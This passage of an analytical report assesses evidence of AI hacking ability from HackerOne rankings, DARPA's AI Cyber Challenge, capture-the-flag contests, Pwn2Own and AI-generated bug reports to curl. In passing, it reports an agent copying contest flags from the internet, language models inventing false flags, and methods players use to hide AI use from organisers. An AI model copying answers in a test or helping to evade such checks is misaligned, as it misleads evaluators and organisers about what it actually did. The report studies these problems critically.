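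Other AI companies now compete for the top of the business ranking. FireCompass (2026) reported that its agent came third among businesses in the United States for the second quarter, while spending about $5,000 a month on computing. The agent filed 150 reports that quarter, of which owners accepted 19 and marked 58 as duplicates. FireCompass blamed the duplicates on having only one shift of people to check findings before submission. Its article called the result the "world's top three", although the ranking covered only US businesses and web applications. Shinobi (2026) published a business ranking dated August 10 with its own AI system in first place. Shinobi's staff also checked every report by hand.

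Shinobi's results also weaken the claim that AI finds only simple flaws. Of the 161 findings the company lists, 17 concern business logic and 62 let someone see or alter another person's data by changing an identifier in a request. Flaws of the second kind can be easy to test for, but the tester must work out who is supposed to have access. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, still considered AI less reliable on flaws that depend on how a business operates, but she would not predict how long people would keep that advantage.

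AI use has become common on HackerOne. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, wrote that the platform received 130 per cent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and attributed the increase to AI tools released in February. HackerOne now verifies hackers' identities before they can submit to paid programmes, and its own AI agents handle nearly half of all reports, closing clear duplicates and spam. Lee, who is on HackerOne's staff, labels January 2026 the "human-only submission era" in a timeline, which is inconsistent with the platform's public recognition of XBOW's lead seven months earlier.

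### Three wordings of one question

Suppose that three forecasting questions had opened in January 2025 and closed at the end of the year.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI rank first on HackerOne? | Yes, in June | XBOW led the US ranking, and HackerOne confirmed it |
| Will an AI rank first worldwide for any quarter? | Probably yes, in August | XBOW announced first place for the second quarter |
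| Will an AI rank first without people checking its reports? | No | HackerOne's rules did not allow it |

The first question would probably have caused an argument, because a forecaster could reasonably have taken "first on HackerOne" to mean first in the world. An AI that led the ranking for a tiny country or an obscure type of target would also count.

The second is clearer, but Waisman wrote in mid-August that XBOW had reached first place the previous week, for a quarter that had ended on June 30. He did not explain how the result could have changed so late. By then, HackerOne had also begun to separate companies from individuals. The question's author would need to specify when to check the ranking and whether to include companies. XBOW's claim alone would be a poor source for resolving the question, and Prins had confirmed only the US result.

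Under HackerOne's existing rules, the third question would have resolved negatively even if a system had found every flaw on the platform. Forecasters would therefore have been predicting whether HackerOne would relax its rules, although the question looks like the strictest test of AI.

### The ranking as evidence about attackers

A company's place in a ranking depends on how well the other participants do. FireCompass came third in its category with 19 accepted reports, fewer than one-twentieth of XBOW's total a year earlier. If individuals use AI as well as companies do, an AI company can fall in the ranking even as AI finds more flaws. The accepted reports behind the ranking are better evidence, because they concern live systems that criminals could also reach. But bounty hunting requires less than a criminal attack, since bounty hunters have the owner's permission and do not need to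 steal data or avoid arrest.

The ranking is also a poor measure of AI's contribution. The default view leaves out AI companies but includes individuals who may rely on AI for nearly everything. In a HackerOne survey that Sprague cited, 85 per cent of hackers said they were building their AI skills. Under the "business" filter, a firm of human testers would have the same label as Shinobi.

Most of the numbers come from companies that sell the system they describe. HackerOne is more independent, but it sells AI tools for handling reports and needs customers to believe that human hackers are still worth paying. Programme owners are the best available judges of the reports, but they publish few of their decisions, so outsiders cannot check XBOW's table against them.

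A company determined to finish first could do so without breaking many rules. It could choose a narrow category, send large numbers of easy reports to unpaid programmes and spend more than it earned. It could also have its human experts find the flaws and submit them under the AI's name, and outsiders would probably not notice. XBOW said it had climbed without a "buffer of untriaged reports from previous quarters", which suggests that a hacker can also carry unjudged reports into a new quarter and collect the points then.

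The ranking has not been stable either. HackerOne changed how it separates companies from people twice in about nine months, and XBOW stopped trying to climb within weeks of reaching first place. HackerOne's 2026 terms also forbid commercial members from training AI models, without permission, on data they obtain through the platform. That could remove one of XBOW's original reasons for taking part, depending on how HackerOne applies the rule to an agent's own records. Whether an AI leads the default ranking in 2027 depends mostly on whether HackerOne keeps its filter. A yearly count of valid reports from autonomous agents, like the 560 that HackerOne published for 2025, would be a more useful measure if HackerOne keeps publishing it and explains how it decides which reports to include.

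## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, so they could count the ones that every system missed, whereas nobody knows how many flaws Big Sleep or XBOW missed in the software they examined.

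Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final a year later. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system before the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits came second, and Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third.

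### The rules of the final

Each challenge was a copy of a real open-source project, such as the file-transfer tool curl or the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on old, public ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organisers avoided reusing the old flaws because a language model might have learned the answers in training. *SoK* is the most detailed account of the contest, but it isn't independent, because some of its authors work at universities that fielded finalists and others at Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to run the event.

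In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, the systems also received a set of recent changes, and a flaw counted only if those changes had introduced or exposed it. All the flaws were in C or Java code.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a crash that a system can cause through a harness, a small program that passes input to part of the software. The systems therefore had to produce proofs of concept but not exploits. Flaws that predated the organisers' changes to a project earned points in the same way.

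The scored round opened on June 26, 2025, after three practice rounds, and lasted about 143 hours. At the start, the organisers cut off the teams' access to their own systems, so nobody could restart one that broke. The systems could reach approved language models and the materials needed to build the software, but not the rest of the internet. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and anything its system submitted after going over either budget earned nothing.

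| Submission | Maximum points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 2 | A repeatable crash |
| Patch | 6 | No more crashes from the flaw, and the software still passes its tests |
| Verdict | 1 | A correct judgement on a warning from an automated code checker |
| Bundle | 7 | Correct links between a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw |

The organisers tested each patch against every proof of concept for that flaw, including those from rival teams. A team lost as many points for an incorrect bundle as it would have earned for a correct one.

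A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. The score for each challenge was

*S* = *A* × (*V* + *P* + *J* + *B*)

where *V* is the points for finding flaws, *P* for patches, *J* for verdicts and *B* for bundles. Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value with time. The organisers multiplied each by

*τ* = 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × time allowed)

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project and six hours to examine a set of changes. The accuracy multiplier was

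*A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of a system's counted submissions that were correct. Duplicate proofs did not count against a system, but surplus patches did.

If a system has six hours and submits a proof of concept after 90 minutes, the time factor is 0.5 + 4.5/12 = 0.875, so the proof earns 1.75 points. A correct patch after three hours earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. A bundle linking the two adds half their combined value, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If the system also submits one useless patch, three of its four submissions are correct, *A* is 0.996 and the score is 9.34. With six useless patches, it has twice as many wrong submissions as correct ones, so *r* falls to one third, *A* to 0.80 and the score to 7.52, a loss of about a fifth.

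A system that immediately found, patched and bundled a flaw earned 12 points, or more if the organisers had also issued a warning about it. A system that only found the flaw earned 2. DARPA chose these weights because it wanted tools that help software maintainers, but the weights make the final ranking a poor guide to which system would help an attacker most.

### What the systems found

At the award ceremony on August 8, 2025, contest manager Andrew Carney reported that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent) (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). News coverage, including CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, repeated these percentages. DARPA later lowered its count of planted flaws to 63 after a review, which raised the shares to 86 and 68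 per cent, according to an editor's note to its article *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The article itself wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found, of which the systems patched 80 per cent.

The article also refers to "63 challenges", while Carney gave 53. Zhang and colleagues explain that there were 53 challenges and 63 planted flaws. Trail of Bits counted 48 challenges because five had no harness and earned no points.

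The systems examined 54 million lines of code and spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, meaning a proof, patch, verdict or bundle. That average is hard to reconcile with the total, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. The accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply only about 430 correct submissions, at roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one system sent more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

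Team Atlanta spent $103,300 in the scored round and received credit for 43 proofs of concept, or about $2,400 per flaw. That figure is not the cost of finding a flaw, because it includes the cost of writing patches and leaves out the money and labour that went into building the system.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, six in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Carney noted that the systems had no proof of concept for three of the Java patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 of the flaws patched. They listed ten flaws in C and 15 in Java.

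Most of the Java flaws on that list make a program run out of memory or exceed its limit on nested function calls. An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a service but probably not to take it over. Two of the ten C flaws are buffer overflows, which are more likely to let an attacker take control. The real flaws are the contest results most like Big Sleep's discoveries, and they have the same weakness as evidence, since nobody knows how many others the systems missed.

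In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37 per cent) and patched 15 (25 per cent). They also found one real flaw, a null-pointer mistake in SQLite that inspired Google to choose SQLite as a target for Big Sleep. The average time to patch a flaw fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final.

DARPA presented the rise from 37 to 86 per cent as progress in the technology, and some of it surely was, but the test had also changed. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed. The organisers dropped that rule for the final and adopted a standard format for the projects, which saved the teams much engineering work. They also gave the teams larger budgets and more control over their computers. The flaws were different too, and nobody has published a comparison of their difficulty.

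### Why Team Atlanta won

The scores below are Carney's, rounded, with the points each team lost to the accuracy multiplier.

| Team | Finding | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
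| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the round. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems stopped earning points about halfway through. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge whose 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, enough to crash a system that managed storage carelessly. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm this because the teams had sent the organisers only part of their logs. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work and never recovered.

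Team Atlanta had prepared for such failures. It says different specialists built the separate systems in its entry, Atlantis, to work in different ways, so one could fail without stopping the rest. Atlantis still silently failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

Theori was about seven points ahead of Trail of Bits before the accuracy multiplier and 8.7 behind after it, so it lost second place and $1.5 million in prize money. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, written before the results, Theori would send up to two patches for unproven flaws for every patch backed by a proof. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta sent no patches for unproven flaws. Fewer than a third of Theori's counted patches were correct, compared with about four fifths of those from the top two teams.

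Most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges. Zhang and colleagues therefore think its third place was more likely due to its system generating many patches at once without removing duplicates than to its gamble on unproven patches. The unproven patches may even have gained Theori more points than they lost.

The rules also let teams affect each other's scores. A patch had to withstand every team's proofs, so a new proof could expose a rival's weak patch. Trail of Bits built its system to look for such opportunities, but nobody has published how many points teams gained or lost this way.

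The ranking is least useful for judging how well teams find flaws, the ability that matters most to attackers. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for finding flaws, behind Team Atlanta, but finished sixth because a bug in its software stopped most of its patches from reaching the organisers.

### Fuzzers and language models

All seven teams used fuzzers as well as language models. To test what fuzzers could find alone, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary ones on every harness with a planted flaw, three times for up to six hours each. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often require carefully structured input, which random data rarely matches.

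The teams' systems found 54 flaws, including 22 that the fuzzers did not find. The researchers credit most of these 22 to language models, the teams' main addition to ordinary fuzzing. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that came with a set of code changes, where a model could read the new code and work out which input would break it. Other flaws lay behind obstacles that a fuzzer gets past only by luck, such as compressed data or a required text pattern. A model can read the rule in the code and write input that satisfies it. Two teams also built fuzzers that aim at particular parts of a program, but these found no flaws in the changed code that the other teams missed.

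This is good evidence that language models helped, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the researchers did not run any team's system with its language model switched off. Running their fuzzers was also easier than competing, since the researchers knew which harnesses led to a flaw and did not have to handle dozens of challenges at once.

The fuzzers' success also makes the 86 per cent less impressive. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tests most of these projects continuously, so a real flaw that a fuzzer could find in six hours would probably have been fixed by now. The planted flaws were new, so the easy ones had not yet been found and fixed. The organisers also made some of them easy on purpose. Their notes show that they meant the flaws in Wireshark, the Linux component systemd and the network tool Shadowsocks mainly to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart.

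For a similar comparison of patches, the researchers gave the proofs and crash reports to an August 2025 version of Claude Code and to a simple agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120, and the simple agent patched 31. But of the patches that passed every automatic test, experts who read them rejected 38 per cent of Claude Code's and 46 per cent of the simple agent's. Some of the rejected patches only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did. The contest organisers also checked patches by hand, as *PatchIsland* (2026) notes, and rejected about a fifth or fewer of the counted patches from the top two teams.

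According to Zhang and colleagues, a team that had reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. Few of the contest's flaws were exceptionally hard, and it mostly rewarded systems that could cope with many large and awkward projects. The teams relied on models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which have quickly become dated, so the results describe what AI could do in mid-2025.

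### The systems since 2025

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million, or $200,000 per team, to help bring the technology into critical software. In August 2025, Trail of Bits invited people to download its system, Buttercup, and run it on a laptop.

More than half a year later, most of the systems were still difficult for outsiders to use. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven systems and found that each was tied to its own team's infrastructure. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and is still built for the contest's cloud environment, which shut down after the final. Trail of Bits, Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team had, however, released standalone versions, and Shellphish had published instructions for running its system locally. Combining the best fuzzer from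 one system with the best patching agent from another was also difficult.

The researchers, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, then built a platform that runs such systems on an ordinary machine, with limits on computing and language-model spending. They moved Atlantis to the platform and tried it on eight open-source projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. These bugs are more relevant to attackers than the planted flaws, since they were in real projects and the contest's organisers did not choose them. But the number is small, and the researchers who adapted the system came from the university that had led its development.

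The released code could help attackers as well as defenders, but so far the same practical obstacles have probably slowed both. A criminal who wanted to find flaws with AI would also have had simpler options, such as a general-purpose coding agent.

Some of the real software flaws from the contest were also still unfixed when Zhang and colleagues wrote their 2026 study. The organisers had reported all the real flaws to the projects' maintainers and were still working with them on those without a fix.

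### Settling a question with the contest

A question such as "Will Team Atlanta win the AI Cyber Challenge?" would have been nearly ideal to bet on. DARPA had published the scoring formula, set a date for the announcement and promised a single winner, and it did not compete or sell any of the systems. A bettor could not have swung the result without corrupting a team or the organisers, and cheats faced disqualification under the rules. Because human help was banned, it was also much clearer than on HackerOne whether a person or a machine had done the work.

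Questions about numbers would have been less safe because the figures later changed. The same 54 planted flaws found by the finalists were 77 per cent of the total on August 8, 2025 and 86 per cent after DARPA's correction. A question about whether they would find at least 80 per cent would therefore have changed from no to yes. So would a question about whether they would find at least 20 real flaws, since DARPA counted 18 and a later count was 25. Either question would have needed to specify in advance whether to use the first announcement or the best later figure.

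The organisers had wide discretion over these counts. Their guide did not fix the list of flaws beforehand. After the round, they used the systems' proofs and their own to work out which crashes came from the same flaw. This can be hard to judge. Shadowsocks, for example, had five planted flaws in a single function that differed only by line number, and several systems mistook them for one. The organisers could also add rules at any time, and DARPA issued a revised guide with scoring changes 20 days before the scored round. If a dispute arose during the round, DARPA could decide it or ask the teams to vote, with its programme manager breaking any tie.

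DARPA had spent two years and millions of dollars on the contest and had reason to want impressive results. It also set the difficulty of the flaws, which gave it more influence than any team over the share that the systems found. None of this suggests that DARPA favoured a team, and its openness made much of the later checking possible.

Forecasters could have learned only a little about attackers from even a perfect count. The contestants had the source code and a harness that reached the flaw, and they could stop once the program crashed. Attackers often lack the source code, and they must turn the crash into an exploit and get past the target's defenders. But the contest shows that, by mid-2025, an AI system could do the early part of that work for days without help.

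The contest was also a single event. DARPA's previous contest for autonomous hacking systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016, so forecasters cannot count on another in any particular year. Someone could run newer systems on the 2025 challenges, and the platform that Chin and colleagues built would make it easier to give each system the same budget. But later models may learn the challenges and their solutions in training once these are public, a problem the organisers tried to prevent by writing new flaws. A yearly forecasting question would need an organiser to plant new flaws each time and keep them about equally hard. The organiser could check the difficulty by running the same ordinary fuzzers on every new set.

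## Hacking contests where AI competes with people

DARPA's contest admitted only machines, and it has ended. Many other hacking contests run every year, and in some of them people and AI systems compete against each other. In a capture-the-flag event (CTF), teams solve puzzles set by the organisers. In Pwn2Own, entrants compete for cash by demonstrating new exploits on current products, such as phones and printers.

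### Capture-the-flag events

Each capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle contains a hidden "flag", a short piece of text that a team can reach only by breaking something, such as a weak cipher or a flawed web page. The team submits the flag for points, so nobody has to judge its method. Most events give more points for puzzles that few teams solve, and speed often breaks ties. In the attack-and-defence format, each team runs a copy of the same flawed software, repairs its own copy and steals flags from the other teams' copies.

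In March 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's hacking ability, opened official AI tracks in two contests run by Hack The Box, a hacking-training company. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The smaller contest, AI vs. Humans, had 20 puzzles and lasted 48 hours. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 puzzles without human help, and the best of them, CAI, came 20th of 403 registered teams. In the larger contest, Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th of 8,129.

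Much of the difference came from the types of puzzle. The organisers of AI vs. Humans chose only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), because agents could do these on their own computers. About two thirds of the puzzles in Cyber Apocalypse required connecting to another machine. Palisade's own entry, a version of Claude Code, had come 21st in AI vs. Humans, but its set-up could not handle puzzles that needed a connection, and it solved only five in Cyber Apocalypse.

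Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests that year, mostly without publicity. The table leaves out an early trial in a student contest.

| Contest in 2025 | Field | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | 10,460 teams, aimed at high schools | 297th, 32 of 41 puzzles |
| AI vs. Humans | 161 teams, by Anthropic's count | 30th, 19 of 20 puzzles |
| Regional student defence contest | 9 teams | 6th |
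| PlaidCTF | Open, very difficult | No puzzles solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Open, very difficult | No puzzles solved |
| Airbnb's contest | About 180 invited company teams | 39th, 15 of 30 puzzles |

Claude was fast when it succeeded. In AI vs. Humans, it kept pace with the quickest human team for about 17 minutes, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if the researcher in charge had not started it 32 minutes late. In Airbnb's contest, it solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and stood fourth, then solved only two more in two days. In PicoCTF, Claude was slowest when a researcher was typing the puzzles into a chat window, and it did much better once it could run hacking tools itself.

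By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had come 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking contests, according to *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). It beat 93 per cent of the teams, which implies a field of roughly 350, and finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. Those two teams usually finish much higher, so the comparison overstates GPT-5's ability if they did not send their best players.

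### The contests of 2026

In March 2026, an AI system built by the company Veria Labs won BSidesSF, a long-running capture-the-flag (CTF) contest with easy to medium puzzles. Several models worked on each puzzle at once, while another passed useful discoveries between them. Of the 688 teams, 16 had the maximum score (Shapira, 2026, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*).

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a player's account of the event. The top ten teams had automated the whole process, and most puzzles were solved within minutes of release. The player solved almost everything with a $100-a-month Claude subscription and a one-line prompt, but this was far from enough to reach the top ten. The player, who came fifth competing alone in 2025, estimated that the same skills without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

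People stayed ahead of AI for longer in harder contests. In July the organisers of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, officially admitted an AI entrant to the final. It came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*).

DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosts the best-known CTF. Its May 2026 qualifier drew 686 teams and allowed AI help as long as people led the work. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) shows that this rule reveals little about how much AI contributed. A joint Brazilian team of about 73 people came 28th. In one puzzle, members copied network traffic by hand from photographs of paper strips and realised that a checksum could help them recover a missing login cookie. Two members tried the calculation with the wrong time for the missing message. A third asked an AI agent, which worked out the right time from other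 messages, and the team got the flag. In another puzzle, agents tried many ways of decoding a radio signal and found nothing.

The August final ran for three days in the attack-and-defence format. Blue Water, which combined members of six teams, won with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team. Georgia Tech's account does not mention AI. The "human-led" rule barred autonomous systems from the qualifier, so forecasters can learn little about what such systems could do from the absence of an AI winner. The same conference hosted a separate contest for autonomous agents, AI Village's *HalCTF*.

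### How many teams did the AI beat?

Companies and researchers often turn a placing into a percentile. If *N* teams entered and an AI came in place *r*, it beat a share of (*N* − *r*) / *N*. For CAI in Cyber Apocalypse, that is

(8,129 − 859) / 8,129 = 89.4 per cent

of registered teams. Registration costs little effort, however, and only 3,994 teams solved even one puzzle. Among those active teams, CAI beat

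(3,994 − 859) / 3,994 = 78.5 per cent.

CAI beat 7,270 teams, but 4,135 of them had solved nothing. Palisade published both versions of CAI's ranking, but its summary used the more flattering one, "top-10%", which was rounded slightly in CAI's favour.

In AI vs. Humans, the same correction lowers CAI's figure from 95 to 87 per cent. In PicoCTF, it lowers Claude's only from 97 to 95 per cent. The "active" group still includes anyone who solved the easiest puzzle and then quit. *CAI* (2025), written by the agent's developers, reports that AI teams in AI vs. Humans had a higher median score than human teams. But the median human team in an open event may be a few people trying it for an evening.

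Palisade also estimated that AI in early 2025 had a 50% chance of solving puzzles that took the median participant about an hour. Casual registrations distort this measure less, because teams that never solve a puzzle contribute no solving time.

### Teams that don't say they used AI

In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, teams could register accounts for AI agents. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had such an account. Together, the agent accounts earned only 4.6 per cent of the points, but that is a poor estimate of AI's contribution because a person can ask a chatbot for the answer and submit it from their own account.

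Hack The Box tried a cleaner comparison in November 2025, giving 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams the same 36 puzzles. The AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but the ratio was only 1.7 among the top 5 per cent. One human-only team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box did not assign teams to the groups at random, so stronger players may simply have been more likely to use AI. The comparison also assumes that the human-only teams did not use AI.

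Other contests suggest that such labels are unreliable. RITSEC, a student-run CTF in the United States, banned people from using AI to solve puzzles in 2026. Its organisers disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams, according to sylvie (2026), who led the puzzle design. They disqualified 28 of the 36 teams that took part from the world's top 50. The clearest sign of cheating was a plausible but false flag that a language model had made up and a player had pasted in without checking. The organisers examined only the top of the table, so they probably missed many cases. One of about 20 appeals succeeded.

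Two of the banned teams appeared to belong to AI companies, one run by Anthropic staff and the other by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards. At BYUCTF, another university event with an AI ban, organisers had to remove 65 teams for AI use and other cheating before they had ten clean ones (camel4, 2026, *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard*).

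Some organisers no longer try to police AI use in a single ranking. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, by Hackfest team lead dax (2026), reports that the Canadian contest used separate AI and no-AI scoreboards. UMassCTF (2026) added an "Old Fashioned" division. These arrangements still rely on players being honest. *CTFs and AI*, by cryptax, lists ways to catch AI use and ways around them. For example, players can delay submitting a flag or have a model add typing mistakes to its explanation.

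### Puzzles that change because of AI

As in DARPA's contest, the puzzles in live events are new to the models, but many easy ones are small variations on old puzzles whose solutions are public. Shapira describes an experiment called CTFusion, in which AI agents solved 14.4 per cent of a public collection of old puzzles and 6.3 per cent of new ones in live contests. Some of that gap may be because the new puzzles were harder. However, when the researchers gave one agent web access, they found 63 cases in its logs where it had copied a flag straight from the internet.

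Organisers are also responding to AI. Include Security reports that people who write difficult puzzles now try to anticipate the next model, and that AI still struggles with poorly documented software. Debono (2026) argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that ordinary CTF rankings increasingly measure how much a team spends on AI. His security company, OtterSec, offered $100,000 to organisers with better formats. For one contest, he built a shooting game in which competitors wrote cheats and bots to beat each other, so teams could keep improving after finding the flaw. Some events now give the hardest puzzles so many points that a single one solved by a person could decide the contest.

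As on HackerOne, an AI could therefore fall in the ranking while becoming a better hacker. Contest results can also improve for reasons other than better AI. Fifteen teams completed Hack The Box's 2026 company contest, up from three in 2025, but the puzzles, the entrants and their tools had all changed, and Hack The Box does not attribute the rise to AI.

### Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is much closer to a real attack, because entrants must take control of a commercial product in front of the organisers, using flaws that nobody planted. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company TrendAI, runs the contest and passes the flaws to the products' makers to fix.

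Pwn2Own Ireland, held in Cork in October 2026, had more than 60 entries, and a random draw decided their order (Zero Day Initiative, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). The organisers scheduled 21 entries for the first day, which produced 32 zero-days (Muncaster, 2026, *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*). Over three days, contestants demonstrated 98 unique zero-days and won $1,262,000 (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). Ikotas Labs, a Japanese team, won overall after earning $300,000 for combining several flaws to break into Google's Pixel 10 phone. Attacks on that phone earned $560,000 in total, according to the headline of *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026).

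We can't tell from these totals what AI contributed. Entrants can prepare their exploits beforehand with whatever tools they like, and the published results list the team and the target. AI does appear in the results as a target, in categories that included AI infrastructure and AI coding agents. A forecasting question that asked only whether "an AI exploit" would succeed at Pwn2Own could therefore resolve positively because somebody hacked an AI product.

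The number of zero-days also depends on which products the organisers choose and how much they pay. If AI led several teams to the same flaw, it would count only once as a unique zero-day. The second-placed team, Xint, earned $150,000 for a Pixel attack that involved a "collision", a flaw that someone else had already found.

### Contest results as resolution sources

CTF scores stop measuring improvements in AI's hacking ability once AI solves every challenge. BSidesSF reached that ceiling in 2026, and Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs in general may be close to it. They recommend tests with active defenders, and DEF CON's final is the closest to such a test. Pwn2Own has no such ceiling, but a successful entry does not show that an attacker could reach a victim's phone unnoticed.

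Only official AI tracks and contests reserved for agents reliably separate AI's work from people's, and even there outsiders must trust that no person helped. AI companies choose which contests to enter and which results to publicise, although Anthropic reported its two scores of zero. Hack The Box and TrendAI also have commercial interests, since Hack The Box sells training and TrendAI sells protection. TrendAI says its customers receive protection against flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative an average of 115 days before everyone else, so it benefits from a long list of discoveries.

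Someone could easily force a "yes" to a question about "an AI winning a CTF", since people hold hundreds of these events a year and a well-funded team could enter a small one. A percentile is even easier to manipulate. Another 4,000 empty registrations in Cyber Apocalypse would have raised CAI's figure from 89.4 to 92.9 per cent. Pwn2Own is much harder to manipulate because success requires a real exploit, although people could do the work and credit an AI, as they could on HackerOne.

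Even the most prestigious contests change from year to year. DEF CON appointed new organisers for its 2026 CTF, a team that had won the previous four finals. Because that team was no longer competing, every other entrant had a better chance of placing highly without becoming more skilled.

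## AI reports to curl and OpenSSL, judged by their maintainers

Contests last a few days, and their organisers can change the rules every year. Long-lived open-source projects offer a longer record, because much the same group of maintainers decides, year after year, whether a report describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. Two useful examples are curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations, and OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections. Researchers have searched both for flaws for many years, so a new find is more significant than one in neglected software.

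### The flood of poor reports to curl

curl opened a bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and received 477 reports over the next five and a half years. The maintainers accepted 73 of them (15 per cent) as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs. They rejected 311 and had one left to judge. curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, writes that the accepted share fell below 5 per cent in 2025 amid an explosion of "AI slop", meaning careless reports generated by AI.

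In May 2025, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Stenberg added that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI's help. By early July, slop made up about a fifth of the year's reports. One early example, marked critical, complained that the code changes for a known curl flaw were public, although all of curl's code is public. Another concerned a server that curl's developers use only for testing.

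Each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour each, and sometimes for as long as three hours, so a report took at least 1.5 person-hours. If 15 per cent of reports are valid, the team spends at least 1.5 / 0.15 = 10 person-hours for each real vulnerability, and if 5 per cent are valid, it spends at least 30. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight poor reports arrived in one week that summer.

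curl stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on March 1 without bringing back the payments.

curl's experience in 2025 was unusual. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the explanation but could not say why curl suffered more than they did.

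### How poor reports distort the data

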